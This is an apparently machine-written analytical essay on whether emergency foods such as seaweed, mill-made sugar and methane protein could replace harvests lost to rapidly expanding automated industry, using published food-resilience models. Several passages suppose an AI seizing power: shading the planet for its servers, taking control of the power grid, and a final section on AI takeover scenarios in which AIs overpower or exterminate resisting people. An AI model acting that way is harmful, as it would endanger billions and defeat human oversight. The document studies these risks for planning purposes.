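Of these threats, air pollution is the hardest to predict the timing of, because its effect on crops depends on which gases factories release and where. Ozone near the ground already damages crops in some farming regions. It forms when sunlight acts on exhaust gases and lasts for days or weeks, so emissions affect crops in the same season.

Suppose that pollution cuts world harvests by 5% now and that the damage doubles each time industry doubles in size. Pollution would then cut harvests by half after 3.3 doublings, which is about as soon as solar panels would if they were built on farmland before other land. Filters that removed 90% of the emissions would delay this by another 3.3 doublings. Both figures are only illustrations, since ozone doesn't rise in proportion to emissions.

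An AI that didn't need healthy people would have less reason to install filters, but it would still have some, because soot and dust reduce the output of solar panels and acidic air corrodes metal.

Oxygen depletion is not an early concern. The air contains about 1.2 million billion tonnes of oxygen. Naudé gives five trillion tonnes as the minimum amount of carbon in all remaining fossil fuels, and burning five trillion tonnes would use up only about 1% of the oxygen. An AI would have to extract oxygen on purpose and on an enormous scale to harm people or crops.

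### Blocked sunlight

Factory smoke would not easily cause anything like a nuclear winter, because rain soon washes soot out of the lower atmosphere. If industry released 8 million tonnes of soot a year and it stayed in the air for a week, the air would hold about 150,000 tonnes. Emissions would have to double 8.3 times for that to reach 47 million tonnes, the amount that cut simulated harvests by up to half. Even that comparison is loose, because the soot in those simulations sits much higher, spreads around the world and stays for years. Solar-powered industry would also lose power as the sky darkened, which would give its operators a reason to stop.

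Deliberate shading could happen much faster. An AI might shade the planet to keep its servers cool, a motive that one team in the forecasting tournament imagined. Reflective particles in the upper atmosphere could begin to dim the sun within months, and industry's doubling time would not help predict when an AI might decide to release them. Crops would lose light immediately, even though the sea would cool slowly.

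A small amount of shading could protect farms. Blocking 1.6% of absorbed sunlight would cancel 3.7 watts per square metre of waste heat, and few crops would suffer much from the loss of light. Blocking 10% would cancel about 24 watts, which would delay the first heat threshold from 6.6 doublings to 9.5. But each further doubling of waste heat would require about twice as much shade. At 119 watts, people would have to either accept the overheating or block about half the sunlight.

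### Dates in the four growth cases

The table below applies these thresholds to the four growth cases. The carbon dioxide row shows when the gas reaches twice today's level, before the resulting warming occurs. The waste heat row includes the delay caused by the ocean.

| | Two-year doubling | One-year doubling | Three-month doubling | One-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panels cover half of cropland, taking farmland first | 4–7 years | 2–3.4 years | 6–10 months | 2–3.4 months |
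| Panels cover half of cropland, spreading evenly over all land | 11–13 years | 5.4–6.7 years | 16–20 months | 5.4–6.7 months |
| Fossil fuels double carbon dioxide | 10 years | 6 years | 24 months | 10 months |
| Waste heat has warmed the planet by 3°C | 16 years | 9 years | 32 months | 12 months |

The rows represent different amounts of damage. Losing half of all cropland could halve the harvest, whereas 3°C of warming might reduce it by less than a fifth. Warming would reach 6°C one doubling time later.

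All the dates are based on energy use doubling at full speed from today's level. But in Binder's build-out model, the first two doublings of energy supply take 3.8 to 6.6 years. This slower start changes the dates for land most, because solar panels could take half the cropland during or soon after those two doublings. With a one-year doubling time, the earliest date for that loss moves from about two years to about four, and the latest from 3.4 years to eight.

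The food response would also not start on the first day of growth. The threshold formula can give the time left to respond if its starting level is set to the damage when governments act. If they waited until industry had taken 5% of cropland, its share would reach half after another 3.3 doublings. That would leave more than six years if industry doubled every two years, but only ten months if it doubled every three months, and a little over three months if it doubled every month.

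## Comparing new food and lost harvests month by month

With an early response and six months of reserves, people could replace farming in time if industry doubled no faster than about every 20 months. Storing surplus crops from the start could lower that break-even doubling time to about 10 months, while slow factory construction could raise it to nearly four years. New foods could feed a minority of people even if industry grew much faster.

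### Two studies that put several foods on one timetable

Pham, García Martínez and colleagues (2022), in *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, planned diets for the severe nuclear winter case. They divided the time after the war into three periods of three to nine months each:

1. People live mainly on stored crops and on animals that farmers slaughter for lack of feed. The stocks are nearly gone after three to six months.
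2. Potatoes become the main food, and seaweed and fibre sugar begin to arrive.
3. Greenhouses and relocated crops bring back some grain, and factories supply single-cell protein from about a year after the war.

For each period, the researchers adjusted the mix of foods to meet as many nutrient needs as possible with 2,100 kilocalories a day. They found no life-threatening deficiencies, although nearly every diet was short of vitamins D and E.

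New foods provide at most 31% of the calories in these "resilient" diets. The diet with that share includes 300 kilocalories a day from methane-fed microbes, 175 from seaweed, 125 from fibre sugar and 50 from spirulina, a microscopic alga. Crops and cattle provide the rest. In the second period, seaweed or sugar provides 170 kilocalories a day, or 8% of the total. Pham and colleagues assumed that trade and industry would keep working, and asked whether the foods could form a healthy diet. They left open whether producers could make enough of them.

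Rivers, Hinge and colleagues (2024), in *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine*, did estimate quantities. They simulated the food supply in each of the 120 months after the same war, and used an optimisation program to find the best times to eat stored food, slaughter animals and harvest seaweed. They report the share of needs met in the worst month, which they treat as the share of people who could get 2,100 kilocalories a day if everyone else got nothing.

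| Measures, each added to those above | Without food trade | With food trade |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | – |
| Less waste, no biofuel after 6 months, no edible feed after 12 | 29% | 52% |
| Rationing, so that stored food lasts through the coldest years | 37% | – |
| People's needs come before animals and fuel | 51% | 69% |
| Resilient foods, including relocated crops and greenhouses | 68% | 109% |

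Better management of existing food therefore adds 36 percentage points without trade, about twice as much as all the resilient foods together. Resilient foods also add less without rationing, 11 points instead of 17, because some people run out of food before the new supplies arrive.

García Martínez and colleagues gave a range of 32–85% for famine without trade in a world with various resilient foods. The table also corrects this range, since only the 32% applies with those foods and the 85% assumes no trade and no response.

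Trade would matter even if harvests stayed normal. Rivers and colleagues find that with 2020 harvests and careful management but no food trade, countries would meet only 94% of needs. New foods can't always make up for lost trade. In the nuclear winter simulation, Nigeria runs short in the first six months, before new foods can help much, because it has small stores and a late growing season. Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2024), in *Food Trade Disruption After Global Catastrophes*, estimate that many countries would lose 50–100% of their food imports after an abrupt loss of sunlight.

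Rivers and colleagues describe their analysis as a best case. They assume that governments have already spent $30–300 million on research, pilot plants and plans. Seaweed farmers start building after one month, factory builders after two, and relocated crops raise yields after ten.

They also start with larger reserves than most researchers use. They track each country's harvest dates, and count sugar, oilseeds and vegetable oil as well as grain. By this count, the world has 12 months of food stored in May, before subtracting waste. They exclude two months' worth that is always in transit or being processed, which leaves ten.

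Even the 109% total would not hold in a world without farms. With trade, resilient foods add 40 percentage points to the total, but about 17 of those points, or 350 kilocalories per person per day, come from relocated crops. Greenhouses, seaweed, sugar and methane protein together provide the other 23 or so. The remaining 69 points of the total come from stored food, animals, fish and the harvests that remain.

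### Why the headline percentages can't be added

Added together, published estimates suggest that new foods could meet 81–82% of the world's calorie needs within a year: 45% from seaweed, 28% from converted paper mills, 5% from factories making leaf protein and sugar, 2% from methane-fed microbes and 1–2% from hydrogen-fed ones. García Martínez and colleagues also cite an estimate of about 30% for greenhouses, which would raise the total above 110%.

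This sum includes food that people can't eat and counts the same builders several times. Rivers and colleagues limit seaweed to 10% of the diet. Meeting the paper mill, methane and hydrogen estimates together would require spending two and a half times the $489 billion annual budget. Leaf protein factories would need many of the same engineers, centrifuges and dryers. Greenhouses would need the fields that industry was taking.

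Rivers and colleagues avoid the double counting by converting two-thirds of the paper mills and putting the remaining industrial resources into methane protein. The costs given earlier show what this leaves:

4,257 × 2/3 × $57 million = $162 billion.

The budget for the first 27 weeks is $254 billion, so $92 billion remains for protein. That would pay for about 190 factories instead of 530, and they would meet a little over 1% of calorie needs at full output. Sugar would add 19% and seaweed 10%, so new foods would meet about 30% of calorie needs after a year.

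Even the 10% from seaweed assumes that farms are built quickly. In the model of Rivers and colleagues, builders add 2,100 square kilometres of farms a day, which takes 70,000 tonnes of rope daily, about 300 times 2016 output. Building 15 million hectares in nine months would be slower but would still take about 80 times 2016 output. That is nearly three times the increase suggested earlier, which scaled the rope estimate to food output. The speed of construction determines how much rope factories must make each day, so a smaller final harvest reduces the need less than it might seem.

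### A monthly balance

The next table applies these figures to an industry that doubles every three months. It assumes that:

- the response starts when industry has destroyed one-sixteenth of the world's harvests, and the damage doubles every three months until nothing is left;
- an undamaged harvest meets 190% of human needs, close to the 191% that Rivers and colleagues estimate for a world that gives no edible crops to animals or fuel makers;
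- livestock eat the surplus while farmers reduce their herds, so people store none of it, but by the time harvests fall below human needs, people get everything;
- reserves hold six months of food, everyone has equal access to them, and farmers harvest evenly through the year.

All the percentages are shares of world calorie needs. The gap is what people have to take from reserves, or go without.

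| Month | Harvest | Seaweed | Sugar | Protein powder | Gap | Months of reserves left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 177% falling to 156% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| 6 | 148% | 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| 7 | 137% | 5% | 9% | 0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| 8 | 123% | 8% | 9% | 1% | 0 | 6.0 |
| 9 | 105% | 10% | 9% | 1% | 0 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 83% | 10% | 19% | 1% | 0 | 6.0 |
| 11 | 55% | 10% | 19% | 1% | 15% | 5.9 |
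| 12 | 20% | 10% | 19% | 1% | 50% | 5.4 |
| 13 | 0 | 10% | 19% | 1% | 70% | 4.7 |
| 14 | 0 | 10% | 19% | 3% | 68% | 4.0 |
| 15–18 | 0 | 10% | 19% | 3% | 68% | 1.3 |
| 19 | 0 | 10% | 19% | 5% | 66% | 0.6 |
| 20 | 0 | 10% | 19% | 5% | 66% | 0 |
| 21 | 0 | 10% | 19% | 7% | 64% | 0 |

For nine months, farmers alone produce enough for everyone, even though they have lost almost half their harvest by the end of that period. Because surplus crops hide the damage, people who watched only the food supply might see no reason to act. Once the shortage begins, the remaining harvest disappears within about one doubling time.

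The reserves run out near the end of month 20. Without any new foods they would run out in month 17, so the new foods gain just over three months for the world as a whole. They also leave a permanent supply, which by month 21 meets 36% of needs, enough for a full diet for 2.9 billion people. If everyone shared it equally, each person would get about 760 kilocalories a day, and nearly everyone would eventually starve.

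A sudden loss of all harvests would leave far less time. The same six months of reserves would run out by the start of month 7, when new foods would meet only 14% of needs. Throup and colleagues warn of a similar gap between stored food running out and resilient foods becoming available.

### The four growth cases

If the response starts when one-sixteenth of world harvests have been lost, four doublings remain before complete ruin, compared with only one if it starts when half have been lost. One-sixteenth is about 6%, slightly less than the loss in the mildest nuclear winter simulation described earlier. Governments that relied on harvest reports alone might mistake a smaller loss for the effect of bad weather, but they could also watch the spread of industry.

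The table below repeats the monthly calculation for each growth case. After the first year, each new wave of methane plants adds about four percentage points every 27 weeks, so the supply of new food is roughly

*share of needs = 20% + 8% × years since the decision.*

At this rate, new foods would meet all calorie needs after ten years.

| Doubling time | Damage at the start | Time until harvests end | Reserves run out | New foods' share of needs then |
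|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 1/16 | 8 years | never | – |
| One year | 1/16 | 4 years | just before year 5 | 60% |
| Three months | 1/16 | 12 months | month 20 | 34% |
| One month | 1/16 | 4 months | month 11 | 30% |
| Two years | 1/2 | 2 years | month 25 | 38% |
| One year | 1/2 | 12 months | month 15 | 32% |
| Three months | 1/2 | 3 months | month 8 | 18% |
| One month | 1/2 | 1 month | month 7 | 14% |

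Everyone gets enough calories only if industry doubles every two years and the response starts early. In that case, new foods meet 84% of needs by the time harvests end, and reserves cover the rest until year 10. If the response starts late, reserves run out after 25 months even at this slow rate of industrial growth.

In the fastest case, starting earlier adds surprisingly little time. Responding at one-sixteenth instead of one-half gives people three more months before harvests end and about four more before reserves run out. In the two-year case, it gives six more years of harvests, enough time to build ten more waves of factories.

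All these dates assume that damage doubles at full speed from the start of the response. If the response began during the slow start in Binder's model, people would have more time, perhaps enough to change the outcome in the one-year case.

#### A calorie supply is not yet a diet

Protein powder would supply most of the extra calories after the first year, but people can't live mainly on protein. According to a review cited by Pham and colleagues, getting 25% of one's energy from protein is safe, but getting more than 35% is dangerous. At 25%, someone who also ate seaweed could eat about 180 grams of microbial powder a day, or roughly 45% of their energy. Adding 25% from sugar and 10% from seaweed would bring the total to 80%.

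In the two-year case, people who kept to these limits would still have to get a fifth of their calories elsewhere. Fat would be the most useful addition. García Martínez and colleagues report that factories could make enough edible fat from substances in crude oil to meet 8–17% of the world's calorie needs. This could fill most of the gap, but the fat factories would compete for the same builders. People could also go over the sugar limit.

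### The break-even doubling time

The slowest doubling time at which the food response fails depends on how much of the ten-year construction programme people can finish before harvests end. Without reserves, new foods have to meet all needs by then. If the response starts at one-sixteenth, four doublings have to last at least ten years, so the break-even doubling time is

10 years ÷ 4 = 2.5 years.

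With reserves, harvests can end sooner. At a doubling time of 20 months they end after six years and eight months, when new foods meet 73% of needs. The remaining gap of 27% shrinks to nothing over the next 40 months. On average it is half that size, so people would have to take

½ × 27% × 40 = 5.3 months of food

from reserves. They would also need a little over half a month's worth just before harvests ended, which brings the total to six months. Faster growth would leave a larger gap, and the reserves would run out.

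Larger reserves help, but less than proportionally. With ten usable months of reserves, as Rivers and colleagues assume, the break-even would fall from 20 months to 17. The extra reserves feed people while the gap is still large, so each month of stored food replaces less construction time than it does at the end.

### How the answer changes with other assumptions

The next table gives the break-even doubling time in months. Growth with a shorter doubling time would leave people short of food. Each row changes one assumption.

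| Assumption | Without reserves | With six months of reserves |
|---|---|---|
| Response starts at one-sixteenth | 30 | 20 |
| The decision comes six months later | 31.5 | 21.5 |
| New foods take twice as long to scale up | 60 | 46 |
| Paper mills have a quarter of the assumed capacity | 35 | 25 |
| Builders switch to ordinary shifts once the first plants open | 23 | 15 |
| People store surplus crops from the start | 12 | 10 |
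| Response starts at one-half | fails at any speed | 91 |
| New foods have to feed only 10% of people | 1.5 | succeeds at any speed |

#### A delay of six months

A six-month delay barely changes the break-even, because the slow growth rates near that point leave years to respond. It would matter far more if growth were fast. If industry doubled every three months, the delay would use up two of the four remaining doublings. Reserves would run out about two months earlier, and new foods would then meet 30% of needs instead of 34%.

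If industry doubled every month, people would make the decision two months after the last harvest. Reserves would run out in month 10, but seaweed would only arrive in month 12 and sugar in month 13. For more than a month, almost nobody would have anything to eat. If people decided promptly, new foods would already meet 30% of needs when the reserves ran out.

#### Slower or cheaper construction

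If the ramp-up times doubled, the break-even with reserves would rise from 20 months to 46, and all four growth cases would fail. This is a realistic risk because the construction times are untested.

If paper mills had only a quarter of the assumed capacity, they would meet 5% of needs instead of 19%, and food would fall slightly short in the two-year case.

In the slower cases, harvests would last long enough for builders to work around the clock on only the first plants and build the rest at an ordinary pace. The same yearly budget would then pay for nearly 50% more capacity, and new foods could meet all calorie needs after about seven and a half years instead of ten.

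In the model by Rivers and colleagues, owners stop building methane plants after month 33 because they need enough years of production to recover the cost. This makes sense if sunlight will return, but owners would have no reason to stop if farming were never going to recover.

#### Storing the surplus

The biggest improvement comes from food that farmers already produce. If governments ended the use of edible crops for feed and fuel as soon as they responded, people could store the surplus until harvests fell below their needs. Starting from one-sixteenth, the surplus would add up to

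1.5 × the doubling time,

measured in months of food. With a one-year doubling time this comes to 18 months of food, three times the original reserves. Everyone could then have enough calories in the one-year case, even if people stored none of the new food.

Storing eighteen months of food would take about 2,600 million tonnes of grain, more than two and a half times current world stocks. People would also have to give up most of their meat, milk and eggs about three years before any shortage began. If governments waited for rising prices to force these cuts, they would lose much of the surplus. Rivers and colleagues point out that farmers and fuel producers might not find it profitable to cut their use of crops within the first six to twelve months.

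The gain is smaller if growth is fast. If industry doubled every three months, the surplus would add four and a half months of food and make the reserves last about seven months longer. If it doubled every month, there would be time to save only six weeks' worth, and farmers couldn't slaughter their herds that quickly anyway.

#### Feeding fewer people

If the response starts at one-half, harvests already meet only 95% of needs. Without reserves, some people would go hungry from the first day, however slowly industry grew. With six months of reserves, everyone could be fed only if industry doubled no faster than about every seven and a half years.

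Feeding only 10% of people, or 800 million, would be much easier. New foods could meet their needs by the seventh month, so the response would succeed at a doubling time of six weeks even without reserves. With reserves, it would succeed at any of the speeds considered. Their own share of the world's stored food would last them six months, almost exactly until the first sugar arrived, and all of it would last them five years.

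This result supports the forecasters who doubt that hunger alone would cause extinction, but more than seven billion people would still die. It also assumes that the survivors live near the mills and seaweed farms, or that someone delivers the food to them. Survivors spread evenly across the world would depend on trade as much as everyone does now.

### If damage continues after farming ends

Even at full output, emergency foods could fail if industry kept growing. Seaweed needs clean water at a suitable temperature, paper mills need forests, and methane plants need gas that industry could burn. If these supplies could withstand four times as much damage as crops, they would fail two doublings after the last harvest. That would be four years later if industry doubled every two years, two years later if it doubled every year, and six or two months later in the faster cases.

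In the two-year case, new foods would then meet all calorie needs in year 10 but lose their supplies in year 12. In the three-month case, the supplies would fail in month 18, before the reserves ran out. Making the foods twice as hardy would postpone the failure by only one more doubling. Even a successful scale-up would only delay the famine unless the expansion stopped or left food producers the forests, coasts and fuel they needed.

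## Checking who controls the factories, power and materials

All the ramp-up times assume that people can direct builders, electricity, gas and ships towards food production. After a nuclear war, few other projects would compete for these resources. During automated industrial expansion, robots might help scale up food production, compete with it for the same resources, or run an industry that people could no longer use.

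### If people stay in control

People who controlled all of industry could stop the expansion. They might still need emergency food, because past emissions would keep warming the planet or one country's factories were ruining another country's harvests. But they would have robots and AI planners to help them produce it.

For a single factory, automation would save only five or six weeks. The table assumes that robots work equally well at all hours.

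| | Design | Construction | Start-up at half output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper mill, published estimate | 4 weeks | 19 weeks | 14 weeks | 37 weeks |
| Paper mill, built by robots | 4 weeks | 14 weeks | 14 weeks | 32 weeks |
| Methane protein plant, published estimate | 4 weeks | 27 weeks | 22 weeks | 53 weeks |
| Methane protein plant, built by robots | 4 weeks | 21 weeks | 22 weeks | 47 weeks |

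Design might gain the most from AI, although the table doesn't show it. The published timetable allows four weeks for design work that usually takes a year. AI that could do the work in four weeks would make the timetable believable without shortening it.

Rope-making should also speed up, because robots could build thousands of rope-twisting machines, and so should production of the plastic film that greenhouses need. Robots could also clear new farmland. García Martínez and colleagues cite an estimate that people could double the world's cropland in less than a year, partly by felling young forest on gentle slopes, and they expect a shortage of machinery to be the main obstacle. If industry's land use kept doubling at the same pace, twice as much cropland would give farmers one more doubling time before they lost half of it. Clearing that much forest would also release a lot of carbon dioxide.

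Robots could do little to speed up the supply of seed stock, because seaweed and alfalfa would still need months to multiply. Safety testing would speed up only partly. Machines can quickly screen leaf protein for known toxins, but García Martínez and colleagues also want evidence that the new foods are safe to eat long term, and that requires waiting while people eat them. Engineers also find many faults in a factory only by running it.

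Automation would help far more by increasing the number of factories. New foods need ten years to replace farming, mostly because the construction budget is fixed. Suppose instead that food builders received a constant share of a growing industry, so that their budget doubled whenever industry did. As before, the response starts when one-sixteenth of harvests have been lost.

| Doubling time | Harvests end after | New foods meet all calorie needs, fixed budget | New foods meet all calorie needs, growing budget |
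|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 8 years | 10 years | 5 years |
| One year | 4 years | 10 years | 3.6 years |
| Three months | 12 months | 10 years | 2 years |

If industry doubled every year, people could then replace farming without touching their reserves. If it doubled every three months, six months of reserves would just about cover the gap, but only if builders could use 22 times today's budget by the second year and switched from protein powder to sugar and fat. If it doubled every month, harvests would end about when the first mills opened.

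### What people could do in advance

People can do much of the slow work before an emergency. They can keep seaweed seed stock alive in hatcheries, run feeding trials, and operate one converted paper mill long enough to find its faults. García Martínez and colleagues propose building a methane protein plant and a sugar plant around the clock as tests, converting a paper mill, and trying to set up seaweed farms quickly. They also want governments to have national plans. Researchers have drafted proposals for Argentina and New Zealand that cover topics such as rationing, fuel, seed stocks and spare parts.

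Such trials would be cheap compared with what depends on them. In 2023 ALLFED estimated that converting a university's small experimental paper plant to make sugar would cost about $2.2 million, less than a hundred-thousandth of the cost of converting every mill. It expected the project to take about 48 months. A research project with three staff doesn't show how quickly mills could be converted in an emergency, but four years for one small plant is much longer than 19 weeks for thousands of mills.

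Little of this work has found funding. ALLFED (2023) sought $160,000–250,000 for technology pilots, including rope twisters and small-scale plants. Two years later Denkenberger, in *ALLFED emergency appeal*, asked for $800,000 to avoid halving the organisation's budget, but the budget was still halved. ALLFED said in a November 2025 appeal that most funders of work on global catastrophes had moved the bulk of their money to AI safety, AI policy and biological risks linked to AI. ALLFED has reason to stress its difficulties when asking for donations, but it had also halved its team and put several food projects on hold.

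In its 2025 appeal, ALLFED sought $100,000 to grow crops in a chamber that imitates nuclear winter, and $200,000–600,000 for a larger growing trial lasting one or two years. Neither trial would test how fast anyone can build a food factory, and nobody appears to have run such a test as of late 2026.

Governments have started to worry about food for other reasons. *For Europe, food security becomes national security* (Tellyn, 2026) reports that cyberattacks, warnings of extreme weather and the wars in Ukraine and Iran have pushed European countries to boost their food supplies. In one attack, hackers raised the temperature of a Swedish supermarket's freezers to 50°C, and the shop had to throw the food away. Larger stocks would help in any emergency, but stockpiling doesn't test how long construction would take.

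### If people and machines compete

People might keep their food factories but have to buy steel, pumps and electricity in the same markets as the machines. In an economy that doubles every year, someone who invests in robots can double their money in a year. Investors would want the same return from a food factory, so each tonne of food would have to earn an extra

*plant cost per tonne of yearly output × 0.69 ÷ doubling time in years.*

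The next table converts this into the amount it would add to the price of a day's calories, using the plant costs given earlier.

| Doubling time | Seaweed from hand-worked farms | Sugar from converted mills | Methane protein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | $0.07 | $0.10 | $0.75 |
| One year | $0.15 | $0.20 | $1.50 |
| Three months | $0.60 | $0.85 | $6 |
| One month | $1.70 | $2.50 | $18 |

Methane protein would become unaffordable first because its factories are expensive and making it takes a lot of energy. If energy prices rose by ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a day's calories from methane protein would cost $1.40–1.90 more. Food from converted mills and simple seaweed farms would stay affordable for longer, and governments could subsidise it for as long as they could tax the owners of the machines.

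Higher equipment prices would also slow construction. If prices doubled once and the food budget stayed the same, new foods would meet about 25% of calorie needs after a year instead of 30%, and would take 20 years instead of ten to meet them all. If prices doubled every time industry doubled in size, the budget would soon buy almost nothing. New foods would then level off at about 50% of needs if industry doubled every two years, or 39% if it doubled every year. Prices need not rise that fast, since a growing industry also makes more steel and pumps, but food builders would benefit only if they kept their share of that output.

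Government seizure could cut food producers off from supplies faster and more completely than rising prices would. A government in an industrial race might requisition gas or transformers, and a protein plant would stop as soon as it lost its gas. Losing a few suppliers could also reduce output by far more than those suppliers' share of it. A study described in ALLFED's 2025 highlights estimates that a war between the United States and Russia might destroy 3% of the world's industrial infrastructure but cut industrial output by 25% as supply chains failed. Seized factories would still be working, but the effect on those trying to build food plants might be much the same. Governments could also requisition steel and workers for food production, as they did for weapons in wartime.

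Farmers would compete for supplies too. ALLFED's 2025 appeal estimates that yields would fall by about 20% if a war disrupted a third to a half of world industry. The remaining crops would contain about one and a half times the calories people need, if people ate them instead of feeding them to animals. Harvests could therefore survive a fair amount of competition for fuel and fertiliser, as long as farmers kept their land.

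Trade is under strain even without this competition. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Making of a Global Hunger Crisis*, published in November 2026, warns that conflict has threatened three major shipping corridors at once, interrupting supplies of fuel, food and fertiliser. In October alone, attacks hit many ships in the Black Sea grain corridor. The food models with the best results assume shipping continues.

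### If people lose industry altogether

An AI that controlled the power grid might cut people off from industry entirely. Nobody appears to have modelled farming in that situation, but a worldwide power failure would have similar effects. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) estimates how such a failure would affect yields, whether caused by a solar storm, nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, cyberattacks or a pandemic.

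The study divided the world's farmland into a grid of cells about nine kilometres across. For each crop, it fitted a statistical model of how yields depend on nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, after allowing for climate and soil. It then changed those inputs to simulate a disaster. In the first year, farmers have about a tenth of their usual fertiliser and pesticides and enough stored diesel to run their machines, but electric irrigation pumps stop. From the second year on, the diesel, fertiliser and pesticides have run out, and farmers rely on draft cattle and manure.

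| | Yield loss in the first year | Yield loss from the second year |
|---|---|---|
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |

(The review by García Martínez and colleagues gives the lower, first-year figure for wheat.) These four crops supply 57% of the calories people eat. If other crops lost about as much of their yield, and people ate everything farmers grew, harvests would fall from 190% of calorie needs to between 99% and 124%. Losing industry would therefore do less harm than losing the fields, at least if food could still be transported. Moersdorf and colleagues assume that some transport continues.

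They expect the real losses to be larger, because they had no suitable data on seeds and several other factors. Most maize farmers plant hybrid seed from specialist companies, and seed saved from those plants may do badly. An earlier study estimated that yields would fall by 60%, leaving enough to meet only 76% of needs. The new farming would also need about 300 million oxen or cows, since Moersdorf and colleagues allow one for every five hectares of the world's cropland. The world has nearly five times that many cattle, but few have ever pulled a plough.

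Yields would fall most in rich farming regions. Parts of central Europe could lose up to 75%, while African farmers, who use fewer industrial supplies, would lose about 26% on average. People would have some time in the first year to build wagons and tools and learn older methods.

If industry had already taken half the cropland, harvests would meet only 49–62% of needs. The methane plants and converted mills would have stopped, so people would need resilient foods that they could produce without factories. García Martínez and colleagues list leaf protein, grazing animals and simple fishing among the food sources that would remain. They cite an estimate that milk from grass-fed cows could meet 8.5% of the world's calorie needs, but they are unsure how well modern dairy cows, bred to eat grain, would cope with straw. Fish supply 1.7% of calorie needs today and would supply less without engines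 and refrigeration.

Jehn considers seaweed suitable for a world without electricity, whereas Moersdorf and colleagues include it in a list of foods that mostly depend on industry in some way. Both may be right. Koreans in the 1600s grew seaweed on bamboo frames, so farmers can grow it without factories. But without factories they could not expand production 90-fold within months, because that takes huge amounts of rope.

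With milk and fish at the levels above, people would still lack 28–41% of their calories, and six months of food reserves would fill that gap for 15 to 21 months. Hand-pressed leaf protein and existing seaweed farms would add a little. ALLFED has studied other ways to manage without industry, such as generating electricity with car engines that run on gas from wood, but these would support essential services rather than large food factories.

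### Whether an AI would let people respond

Greenblatt and Levin disagree about what would happen after an AI takeover, and their views have different consequences for food planning.

If the AIs had no motive to spare people, emergency food would at best keep people alive until industry also took the forests, coasts and gas fields. But in Redwood Research's notes, Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a slight motive, and thinks that would usually be enough because they would give up so little by sparing people.

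The figures for food support him on how much this would slow industry. Feeding eight billion people entirely on methane protein would take four to six terawatts, about a quarter of the energy the world uses now. If industry doubled every year, setting aside that much energy today would delay its growth by about five months. The delay would be under a month once industry was about four and a half times its present size, which is roughly when solar panels might cover half the world's cropland. At 100 times its present size, the delay would be little more than a day. These figures leave out shelter and cooling, so the full delay would be longer.

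If Greenblatt is right about the motive, the AI would control the factories, so how fast it could build would matter far more than how fast people could. Even a well-meaning AI that started late would have to wait about 18 weeks for the first sugar, and would need to leave enough farmland in use until then.

Greenblatt gives about a 20% chance that a slight motive to keep people alive would not be enough, for example because an AI was very impatient or caught in an industrial race. An AI might also neglect such a small priority, as he thinks human organisations do. A race could leave people in control of some factories for a while, and how quickly they built emergency food production would then affect how many people survived. He guesses that a takeover would kill about half of all people on average. He puts the chance that industrial expansion would kill a large share of people at 25%, including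 the chance that it kills everyone.

Levin expects either few people to die or nearly everyone. He thinks industry is unlikely to starve billions slowly while others survive, because the AI would have to care enough about people to overpower them without killing them, but too little to mind their deaths as a side effect. He expects people to fight back, and then either they would win or the AI would exterminate them to remove the threat. He also says that hospitals, armies and supply chains keep deaths low until they fail, when deaths can rise suddenly. He compares this with airliner crashes, where about half of fatal accidents kill everyone on board.

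Levin gives a 63% chance that AI will kill fewer than 1% of people, an 8% chance that it will kill between 1% and 99%, and a 29% chance of extinction or a tiny captive remnant. He puts average deaths after a takeover at 89%. That fits if the two worse outcomes are the takeovers and half of all people die in the middle one:

(29% + ½ × 8%) ÷ 37% = 89%.

On that reading, 22% of takeovers would still end somewhere in the middle, so even on his view, food supplies could sometimes determine how many people survive.

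The airliner comparison is weak evidence about famine. A crash strikes all the passengers within seconds, but food shortages kill the poor first, and the rich and people in well-stocked countries survive longer. Levin's point about resistance is stronger because it applies to the most gradual forms of expansion, which people would have years to notice. Emergency food could also feed people fighting for control, though they would have trouble defending large, fixed targets such as paper mills and gas plants. If the fighting lasted less than five months, they would have only reserves and the remaining harvests to eat, because no new factory would open in time.
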